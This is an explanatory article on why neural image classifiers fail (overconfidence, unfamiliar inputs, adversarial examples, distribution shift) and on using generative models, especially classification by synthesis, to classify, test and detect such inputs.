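# Safer classification by synthesis: using generated inputs to classify, test and train neural classifiers

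## How neural classifiers fail, and what generated inputs can do about it

A neural classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers build it by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Neural classifiers read handwriting, sort X-rays and recognise road signs, and are often very accurate on inputs that resemble their training examples. On other inputs they can be wrong while reporting near-certainty. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors with generative models, which learn to produce new inputs resembling the training data. A model that can produce any plausible handwritten digit can be used to check whether an image could be a digit at all, a check that ordinary classifiers lack.

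### From scores to probabilities

Most neural classifiers are discriminative: they learn p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. For K classes the network computes K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program outputs the class with the largest probability, and people often read that probability as the classifier's confidence.

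The denominator is the sum of all K numerators, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the input is. No entry in the list stands for "none of these", which *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls a closed-world assumption. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and any evidence that the input poorly fits every class cancels out.

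Although the class probabilities must sum to one, a network could still give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K when shown something strange. In practice, networks often give one class a high probability instead. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, its mean confidence was 91%.

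*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves one reason for this. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays inside a single region. The gaps between the scores then grow linearly with α, and the top softmax probability approaches 1. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped them back to the valid range. Across four datasets, conventionally trained networks kept a confidence above 95%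 on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. In an older design, the radial basis function network, the scores fade with distance from the training examples and the probabilities tend to 1/K, which suggests that the overconfidence comes from the network's architecture at least as much as from softmax.

### Three causes of error

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source that the training data did not represent. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and showed it characters from Omniglot, a collection of letters from many alphabets. The classifier's mean confidence on these characters was 86%, but none of its labels was right, so it should have abstained.

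An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually within a small set limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Hein and colleagues altered test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They changed each picture by at most a tenth of the brightness range at any point. Their standard network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on the original pictures and 1.000 on the altered ones. An adversarial example still has a correct label, which is the label of the original input.

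Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. It can happen without anyone intending it, even when the classes stay the same. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite a 40–45% fall in accuracy when models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify household objects photographed from unfamiliar angles. A classifier that abstained on every such photograph would be useless in a home.

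Many papers use "out-of-distribution" for both new classes and changed conditions. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) calls new classes semantic shift and changed conditions covariate shift, and for the latter gives the example of rain for a network trained on sunny images. The distinction matters because a detector that only flags an input as unusual doesn't indicate whether to reject it or make a further attempt to classify it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that standard detectors typically cannot tell the kinds of shift apart.

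Fixing one kind of error can leave others almost unchanged. Hein and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, including noise tuned to raise the network's confidence. Mean confidence on tuned noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112. On adversarial examples it fell only to 0.633, and on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, it stayed at 0.764.

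The broadest comparison comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. More accurate models also do better on shifted data, so they fitted a trend β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and credited a model only with the excess:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

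By this measure, robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Models hardened against attacks were a partial exception, with an average excess of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But their actual accuracy on that test was 8.5 points lower, on average, than that of the same networks without hardening, because hardening had lowered their baseline accuracy so much. Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped with several natural shifts, and it came nowhere near closing the gap.

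A newer paper, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), supports the main point. It followed networks through fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on a narrower task. On one set of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose to about 25%, then fell to about 10% as ordinary accuracy settled near 90%. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches, moved with ordinary accuracy.

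### Measuring and resisting attacks

To say that an alteration is small, one needs a measure of size. Write δ for the list of changes to the numbers that make up an image. Researchers use three measures:

- L0 is the number of entries that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an L0 of 3,072, an L2 of about 1.74 and an L∞ of 0.031. Shifting a single number by 0.5 gives an L0 of 1 and an L2 and L∞ of 0.5. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows the single large change but not the small change to every number, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 does the reverse. A defence built for one limit may therefore give little protection under another.

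The measure also affects what a hardened model learns. An L2 limit applies to the whole image, so a model gains by also using the background, because the attacker must then spread the allowed change over more pixels. L∞ limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can alter the background without having to change other pixels less. Moayeri and colleagues derived this for a linear model, where L∞ training increases the use of background-like features only if they are larger in scale than the features that define the class. They then tested twenty adversarially trained image models and found that these relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models do, especially after L2 training. This reliance can cause errors under distribution shift, when backgrounds change. However, the effect can reverse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026)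 shows in theory and on simulated data that L∞ changes to the training inputs reduce reliance on misleading features when those features are only moderately correlated with the label.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated limit. An input counts as correct only if the classifier labels the original correctly and the attacker finds no allowed change that alters the answer. The usual attacker has full access to the network and runs projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss L shows which direction of change in the input raises the error fastest. PGD takes a small step of size α that way, moves the result back inside the limit (the operation Π below), and repeats:

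$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)$$

Robustness remains hard to achieve. On CIFAR-10, the hardened models in *VanillaBench* (2026) score 82–94% on unaltered images and 27–64% under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

A failed attack proves little, because a better one might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and the gap can be huge. One common cause is gradient masking, in which the defence obscures the gradient that attackers use to search for errors but doesn't remove the errors. It can do so with a step that has no usable derivative, with random alterations that make the gradient noisy, or with a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference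 and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For example, when a defence first passed the image x through a cleaning function g, they ran g as usual but computed the gradient as if g had left x unchanged. This approximation was good enough for the attack because g(x) is close to x. They countered random alterations by averaging the gradient over many draws.

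Two signs suggest that a defence is masking its gradients. Attacks that use no gradient beat attacks that do, or an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under an unlimited PGD-style attack, which could only mean that the attack had stalled. The problem persists in newer defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes. One of them resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients, while two designs that produce more realistic images lost little accuracy.

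An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, researchers were expected to try such attacks on their own defences. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose creators had done so. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen.

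Automated attacks are still useful as a minimum test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It combines two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 cases, and by more than 10 points in 13, including one digit classifier that fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

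Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it is still best treated as one. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives every class a twin output, trains the network to send attacked inputs to the twin, and counts the twin as the original class. AutoAttack pushes an input away from its true class and into the twin, so the input is still classified correctly. An attack that pushed inputs away from both the class and its twin cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

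### Letting a classifier abstain

A classifier that can't give the right answer can still avoid harm by declining to answer. In selective classification, it abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. The table ranks ten invented predictions from a digit classifier by confidence. Each row shows the coverage and risk with the threshold set just below that row's confidence.

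| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong (the input is a letter) | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.61 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.48 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

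An operator who will accept no errors can cover 30% of these inputs. If the letter had scored highest, at 0.995, risk would start at 100% and never fall below 14%, so no threshold would make the classifier safe. A plot of risk against coverage makes this easy to see. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a standard network tested on ordinary MNIST digits could cover around 90% of the test set without an error.

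Only the order of the predictions matters here, so confidence can be useful for abstaining even when it is useless as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean confidence of 92% on printed letters, yet it gave a random digit higher confidence than a random printed letter about 85% of the time. That is far better than chance, but many letters still received higher confidence than many digits.

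### Models that generate data

A generative classifier starts from the opposite end. It learns p(x|y), how inputs of each class are distributed, and picks the class that best accounts for the input. Bayes's rule connects this to the probability of a label:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{j}p(x\mid j)\,p(j)}$$

These probabilities also sum to one, but the denominator is now p(x), the density of inputs like x across all classes. In principle, a very low p(x) indicates that the input belongs to none of the classes. The density a model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood, and the main kinds of generative model differ in whether they provide it.

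A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a latent vector (a list of random numbers) into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training set. The two train against each other until generated images are hard to tell from real ones. A GAN can generate images, but it doesn't compute how likely a given image is under the distribution it has learned.

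A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a range of likely latent vectors, and a decoder, which maps a latent vector back to an image. Training improves the accuracy of reconstructions and keeps the latent vectors close to a fixed distribution. It does this by maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable substitute for the log-likelihood that never exceeds it.

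A flow turns a latent vector into an image through a series of reversible steps. Running the steps backwards recovers the latent vector of any image, and tracking how much each step stretches or squeezes the space gives the image's exact likelihood.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training data. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. It gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood (the ELBO), and a variant that treats the steps as one continuous path gives the likelihood itself, up to numerical error.

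Researchers have used generative models in four ways to address classifier errors. A generator can serve as the classifier. Wang and colleagues, at Berkeley, trained one for each digit and chose the label whose generator came closest to reproducing the input. A generator can also clean an input before an ordinary classifier labels it, to try to remove adversarial changes. It can produce test inputs that reveal a classifier's errors before users encounter them. Finally, it can supply training data, including for adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used adversarial training, training networks on attacks made against them as they learned. Classifying or cleaning inputs with a generator requires running it for every prediction, whereas generating tests or training data doesn't slow the finished classifier.

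## Classifying an image by trying to generate it

Wang and colleagues began with an ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST digits. They tested it on a mixture of digits and the 32,460 handwritten characters of Omniglot, with digits making up 24% of the images. Classifying a character as any digit counted as an error, so an ideal selective classifier would have classified 24% of the images and abstained on the rest.

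No confidence threshold made the network safe on this mixture. Even at the highest possible threshold, 343 of the 5,644 accepted images were Omniglot characters, a risk of 0.061. Raising the threshold further could not help because all 5,644 images had the same confidence, probably due to rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a softmax probability becomes exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds the others by about 17. Ranking the images by the size of this lead would break the tie, but it might not rank the digits above the Omniglot characters, since Hein and colleagues proved that the lead can keep growing as inputs move away from the training data.

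The figure of 0.061 also depends on the mix of digits and characters. About 1.1% of the characters reached the top score, against roughly 53% of the digits. The same network would have had a minimum risk of about 2% with equal numbers of digits and characters, and about 0.1% with one character for every 19 digits. So the severity of the flaw depends on how often a classifier receives inputs it should not label, which its builders may not know in advance.

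### One generator for each class

Classification by synthesis, the alternative that Wang and colleagues proposed, does without softmax. They trained a separate generator G_k on the images of each class k, which for MNIST means ten generators. To classify an image x, a program searches each generator's latent vectors z for the one whose image is closest to x:

$$d_k(x)=\min_z \lVert x-G_k(z)\rVert_2$$

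The classifier chooses the class with the smallest distance, and a smaller distance means higher confidence. It can abstain when even the smallest distance exceeds a threshold. Unlike softmax probabilities, which must sum to 1, the ten distances have no fixed total, so they can all be large at once.

The distance is a substitute for the likelihood p(x|y), which a GAN cannot compute and which is itself a flawed test of familiarity. The distance does not account for how common an image is within its class, so an unusual style of 7 counts as a perfect match if the generator can produce it at all.

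The program starts the search by drawing random latent vectors, generating an image from each and keeping the vector whose image is closest to x. It then improves that vector with L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses the gradient and an estimate of curvature to choose each step. A VAE's encoder computes a latent vector for x directly, and that vector can either start the search or replace it. Wang and colleagues found that using the encoder gave better accuracy. Their generators were small, with latent vectors of 15 numbers for the GANs and 10 for the VAEs.

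The method is similar to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the most similar training image, but a generator can produce images that are not in the training set. Wang and colleagues expected this to raise accuracy as long as generators for different classes did not produce the same images. A simple nearest-neighbour search takes longer as the training set grows, whereas the time for classification by synthesis depends on how long the search through generated images runs. Both methods can show the matching image as a reason for the answer.

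Nearest neighbours classified 96.91% of the MNIST test digits correctly, the GAN version 97.81% and the VAE version 98.35%. The VAE version got some digits right even though the training set had no similar image of the correct class, because it could generate one. A plain convolutional network in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) was still more accurate, scoring 99.1% with little more than half as many errors as the VAE version.

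The generators did better on the mixture of digits and Omniglot characters, where their risk fell to zero as coverage shrank. At higher coverage, the ordinary network made fewer errors because it was better at telling one digit from another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a character that the ordinary network labelled with the highest possible confidence. The closest image any GAN generator could produce was around 10⁻² away on their distance scale, compared with around 10⁻³ for MNIST digits.

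A hybrid method uses the generators to decide whether to answer and the ordinary network to choose the label. If the smallest of the ten distances is below the threshold, the network classifies the image; otherwise the program abstains. The hybrid's risk was equal to or lower than the ordinary network's at every level of coverage.

This gatekeeper still needs a generator search for every image, including those the network would have labelled correctly by itself. It also offers little protection against small adversarial changes. A slightly altered 3 remains close to images that the generators can produce, so it passes the gate and reaches the network that the attacker meant to fool. The 2018 analysis-by-synthesis model, designed to resist such changes, uses the generators to choose the label as well.

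### Two points in a plane

Distance to a generator's images can be a better warning than distance from a boundary, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose generator A can produce every point on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and generator B every point on the segment from (0, 2) to (1, 2). A discriminative classifier trained on the same data draws its boundary halfway between the segments, at height 1. Suppose also that its score for the winning class exceeds its score for the other class by four times the distance to the boundary.

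| Point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to boundary | Softmax probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| (10, −5) | 10.3 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

Both classifiers label both points A. The point (10, −5) is far from all the training data, but the discriminative classifier is more confident about it than about (0.5, 0.3) because it is farther from the boundary. A's lead there is 24, large enough that its probability rounds to 1. Classification by synthesis is more confident about (0.5, 0.3), and with a threshold of 1 it would label that point and abstain on (10, −5).

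The example works because it assumes that each generator produces exactly its own segment, and because the nearest point on a segment is easy to find, but neither condition is guaranteed for images.

### The case for safety and its premises

The argument that classification by synthesis is safer rests on four premises:

1. Each generator can produce every image in its class.
2. It can produce nothing else.
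3. The search finds the closest image that the generator can produce.
4. Images that are close in pixel distance have the same meaning.

If all four premises hold, a digit will be close to images from its own generator and far from those of the other nine, while an Omniglot character will be far from the images of all ten generators. The program will then either give the right label or report a large distance. The premises differ in how likely they are to hold and in how much harm results when they fail.

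### Whether a generator covers its class

Wang and colleagues found a handwritten 6 that neither the GAN nor the VAE could reproduce. The GAN and VAE versions of the classifier each gave it a different wrong label. But the GAN version's confidence was in its lowest 5.48% and the VAE version's was in its lowest 7.07%, so even a lenient threshold would have rejected both predictions. When a generator misses part of a class, familiar inputs tend to look strange to the classifier, which reduces coverage more than safety.

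With more complex images, covering the class can conflict with the second premise. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched for latent vectors that would reproduce given pictures in StyleGAN, a generator trained on photographs of human faces. Searching over StyleGAN's ordinary latent vectors, which have 512 numbers, didn't give reasonable matches. They got good copies of faces by giving each of 18 layers in the generator its own vector, 9,216 numbers in total. But the extended search also gave fairly good copies of cats, dogs, cars and paintings.

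The quality of the match still carried some information. On a test set of 25 pictures, the average mismatch, which combined differences in pixels and in learned features, was 0.31 for faces, 0.75 for cats and 1.39 for cars. But when Abdal and colleagues moved a face 140 pixels to the right, its mismatch was 0.78, so a cutoff that rejected the average cat would also have rejected that face.

### Whether it produces anything else

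The second premise failed even on MNIST. The GAN generator for 8 produced an image so close to a handwritten 5 that the program labelled the 5 as an 8. The VAE generator for 6 did the same. This error is more dangerous than failing to reproduce the 6, because a close match gives high confidence even when the class is wrong. In the plane example, if generator B could also produce the point (0.5, 0.3), that point would get the label B at a distance of zero. Wang and colleagues saw similar results with several newer kinds of GAN.

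The hybrid can tolerate this overlap. A 5 that the "8" generator can imitate is still a digit, so the gatekeeper should let it through, and the network then assigns the label. The hybrid fails only if the generators can produce images that are not digits.

Much of the evidence on that point comes from autoencoders, which, like VAEs, have an encoder and a decoder. An autoencoder decodes only the latent vector that its encoder produces. A full search over the same decoder's latent vectors would find a match at least as close. So if an autoencoder can rebuild an image from outside its class, classification by synthesis with that decoder would accept the image too.

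Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained an autoencoder only on 8s and found that it also rebuilt 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. To see why, they followed a path through the latent space from one 8 to another, and some of the images along the way looked like 1s. Training had fitted the decoder at the latent vectors of actual 8s but had not constrained its output between them. This problem arises more easily with varied classes than with simple ones.

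Detection scores reflect this effect. Perera and colleagues measured how often a random image of another digit got a higher novelty score than a random image of the digit the model was trained on, so guessing would score 0.5. AnoGAN, which searches a GAN's latent space for the closest image much as Wang and colleagues did, scored 0.992 when trained on 1s but only 0.849 when trained on 8s.

They tried to enforce the premise during training. Their model confined latent vectors to a bounded cube and spread the known digit's images evenly through it. A discriminator helped train the decoder to turn random points in the cube into images of that digit. Because random points leave gaps, the program also searched for points that gave poor images and trained the decoder on them. These steps raised the average score on MNIST from 0.957 to 0.975, and the full model scored 0.939 on the 8s. On CIFAR-10,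 where objects vary in position and background, the average was only 0.657.

A generator can also reproduce inputs far outside its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proved this for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder with one latent number, fitted to segment A in the plane, would reproduce every point on the line through A, so the point (1000, 0) would have an error of zero. ReLU networks can behave the same way, because they too can become linear beyond the edge of the data.

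Bouman and Heskes then looked for such failures in an autoencoder that was trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and had only two latent numbers. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Restricting the search to latent vectors like those seen in training would prevent some of these failures, but not all. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reproduced a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits. The blend's latent vector lay where the two classes met.

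Whether these failures occurred depended on the chosen digits and the random seed. They sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. This makes them hard to rule out by testing a finished model on a few kinds of unfamiliar image.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains the blends geometrically. Suppose one class varies along one direction and a second class along another. A linear model that reproduces both classes must also reproduce every sum of the two, including images that belong to neither. A nonlinear model can avoid this, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will, because the training loss measures errors only on training images. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on 4s, 5s and 7s also reproduced 1s with little error.

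The remedy adds altered copies of the training images. Training teaches the model to return the clean original and penalizes output that stays too close to the altered copy. The detection score for unfamiliar digits rose from 0.893 to 0.929 with this method, a second autoencoder trained in the latent space of the first, and two further changes to training. The guarantee covers only alterations like the ones used in training, so an unfamiliar image of another kind may still go undetected.

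Wang and colleagues trained one generator per class, so no single model had to cover several classes. But even one class can be varied enough that a generator trained on it produces images of something else, as the autoencoder trained on 8s did.

### Whether the search finds the best match

The distance from an image to a generator's output has many local minima, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a poor match. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether a four-layer ReLU generator can produce a given output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, the time needed for exact inversion grows exponentially with the number of latent variables in the worst case.

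These results concern the hardest possible generators, and trained ones may be easier to invert. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) looks for conditions under which an algorithm provably recovers the latent vector. It starts from images the generator made, so it doesn't show what happens with a real photograph or an Omniglot character. The difficulty also depends on the number of latent numbers. If each one doubles the work, 15 of them multiply it by 32,768, which is manageable, but the 9,216 in the extended StyleGAN search would make it infeasible. A classifier also needs only a match close enough to give the right ranking, not an exact one.

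The starting point of the search affects the result. For faces, Abdal and colleagues got an average mismatch of 0.309 when they started from the average latent vector and 0.351 when they started from a random one. For cats, dogs, cars and paintings, the random start was slightly better. A classifier that compares distances across generators could therefore choose the wrong class because one search happened to go better than another.

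A poor search is less dangerous for the gatekeeper. It can only overestimate the distance, so it may reject a digit but will never accept an image that a perfect search would reject. A better search can even make the gatekeeper less safe, because if a generator can produce Omniglot characters from unusual latent vectors, a stronger search is more likely to find those vectors.

### Whether pixel distance tracks meaning

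Suppose a 1 is drawn as a white stroke on a black background, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, so the L2 distance between the two images is √80, or about 8.9. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3. By this measure, the 1 is closer to a blank image than to a copy of itself slightly to the right. A generator can make up for this by producing strokes in every position, but the method then depends more on the first premise.

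Pixel distance also favours images with little detail. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and tested whether its reconstruction error could identify degraded ones. Strongly blurred photographs had roughly one-ninth the squared error of sharp ones, because the VAE reproduced smooth areas better than fine texture. Across seven tests with blur, a degraded photograph had a higher error than a clean one only about 13% of the time, far worse than guessing. Their method, which used some artificial blur in training, raised this to about 90%.

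Wang and colleagues used only L2 distance but suggested replacing it with a neural network trained to judge whether two images show the same class. They also recognized that the search could then find images that get a high similarity score without resembling the input. Such a network would be open to the same kind of manipulation as the classifiers it was meant to improve. Still, some use of learned features seems hard to avoid with complex images. Abdal and colleagues could not get high-quality matches from pixel differences alone, so they added differences between the features that an image classifier computes.

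Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, moved the whole comparison into learned features. A network first turns the image into a list of features z, and a separate small autoencoder for each class tries to rebuild that list. The reconstruction errors d₁ to d_K then replace the usual scores in a softmax:

$$p(y=k\mid z)=\frac{e^{-\gamma d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma d_j}}$$

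Here γ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in error. The network and the autoencoders train together, which lowers the error for the correct class and raises it for the others. The method needs no search, and it addresses two of the premises because the features can leave out the background and the training discourages each autoencoder from reconstructing other classes.

The method distinguished known from unknown classes much better than an ordinary softmax network. Huang and colleagues measured how often each ranked an image of a known class above one of an unknown class. On CIFAR-10, with some classes held out as unknown, their method did so 91.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for softmax. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the figures were 82.3% and 57.7%.

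However, reconstruction error alone was not enough to detect unknown classes. Images from these classes produced weak features, which are easy to reconstruct, so the errors were misleadingly small. Huang and colleagues had to correct for feature strength and add two more scores. An autoencoder that works on features also can't detect anything the network has already discarded, whereas a generator that works on pixels has to account for the whole image.

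### How much one pair of datasets can show

Wang and colleagues based their evidence for safety on a single pair of datasets, MNIST digits and Omniglot characters. MNIST is easy for generators because its images are small, with one centred object on a plain background. They acknowledged that they knew of no generative model that could reliably capture photographs as complex as those in ImageNet, and that extending the method to harder images would take much more work.

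Some ordinary networks also separate this pair easily. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence ranked a random digit above a random Omniglot character 96% of the time. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reported 100.0% on the same measure, and a threshold that kept 95% of the digits let through 0.0% of the characters. Part of what Wang and colleagues observed must therefore be due to the particular network they trained.

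A good ranking score does not rule out their result, however. Suppose that 1.1% of characters tie with 53% of digits at the top, as in their test, and that every other character ranks below every digit. The ranking score would be above 99%, yet the risk on their mixture would be 0.061 at the strictest threshold, and no other threshold could bring it below about 0.033, the risk when every digit is accepted. Ranking scores average over all pairs of images, but for an operator who wants almost no errors, the few unfamiliar images given the highest confidence matter most. Risk at low coverage is the better measure for that operator, and the generators did best on it.

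The best method can depend on the kind of unfamiliar image. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning* mixed MNIST digits with equal numbers of outliers and scored methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong labels and missed outliers. With Omniglot as the outliers, its method, which uses features trained to reconstruct the image, scored 0.793, against 0.592 for softmax and 0.680 for a detector called Openmax on an ordinary network. With random noise as the outliers, it scored 0.826, about the same as softmax, while Openmax scored 0.890. Replacing the reconstruction method's distance measure with a one-class support vector machine, an older technique for drawing a boundary around familiar data, raised its score on noise to 0.979 but lowered its score on Omniglot to 0.702.

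## Whether a generative model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Wang and colleagues used distance partly because a GAN can't compute a likelihood. With models that can, a simpler safeguard is to fit a single model to all the training data and abstain whenever an input's likelihood is too low, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. This assumes that a model trained to give its training data a high likelihood will give anything else a low one. The assumption seems safe because a probability density has a fixed total, so raising it in one place lowers it somewhere else.

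The assumption that unfamiliar inputs receive low likelihoods failed on ordinary image collections. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a gap of about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. Likelihoods were higher throughout the house-number set, not just for a few outliers. A threshold that accepted most CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore accept nearly all the house numbers.

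Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, likewise gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than new clothing pictures (1.833 against 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely). Models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their own training data. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, showed the same effect. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the CIFAR-10 model gave SVHN the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

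### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the one-way pattern to variance. Suppose the training data p and the unfamiliar data q have the same average image. Near that average, a quadratic curve approximates the model's log-likelihood. For a version of Glow whose steps stretch space by the same amount everywhere, the average difference then comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta(x)]\approx\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,(\sigma_{q,i}^2-\sigma_{p,i}^2)$$

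where σ² is the variance of each pixel value and h is the curvature of the log-likelihood. The curvature is negative, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood. Summed over pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts the wrong order whatever weights the model has learned. It also predicts that moving pixels towards mid-grey should make images more likely, and it did. An image of one constant colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far better than any real photograph's average.

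A more general account doesn't depend on the type of model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity:

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the new data, or how unpredictable they are. The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits them, and only this term reflects unfamiliarity. The Glow results allow a rough estimate of it. A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN, so the entropy of SVHN can't be much above that. At least 0.33 of the 2.389 bits under the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,000 bits per image, must then come from the KL divergence. The CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN badly, but CIFAR-10 photographs still have a higher total, most plausibly because they are much more varied.

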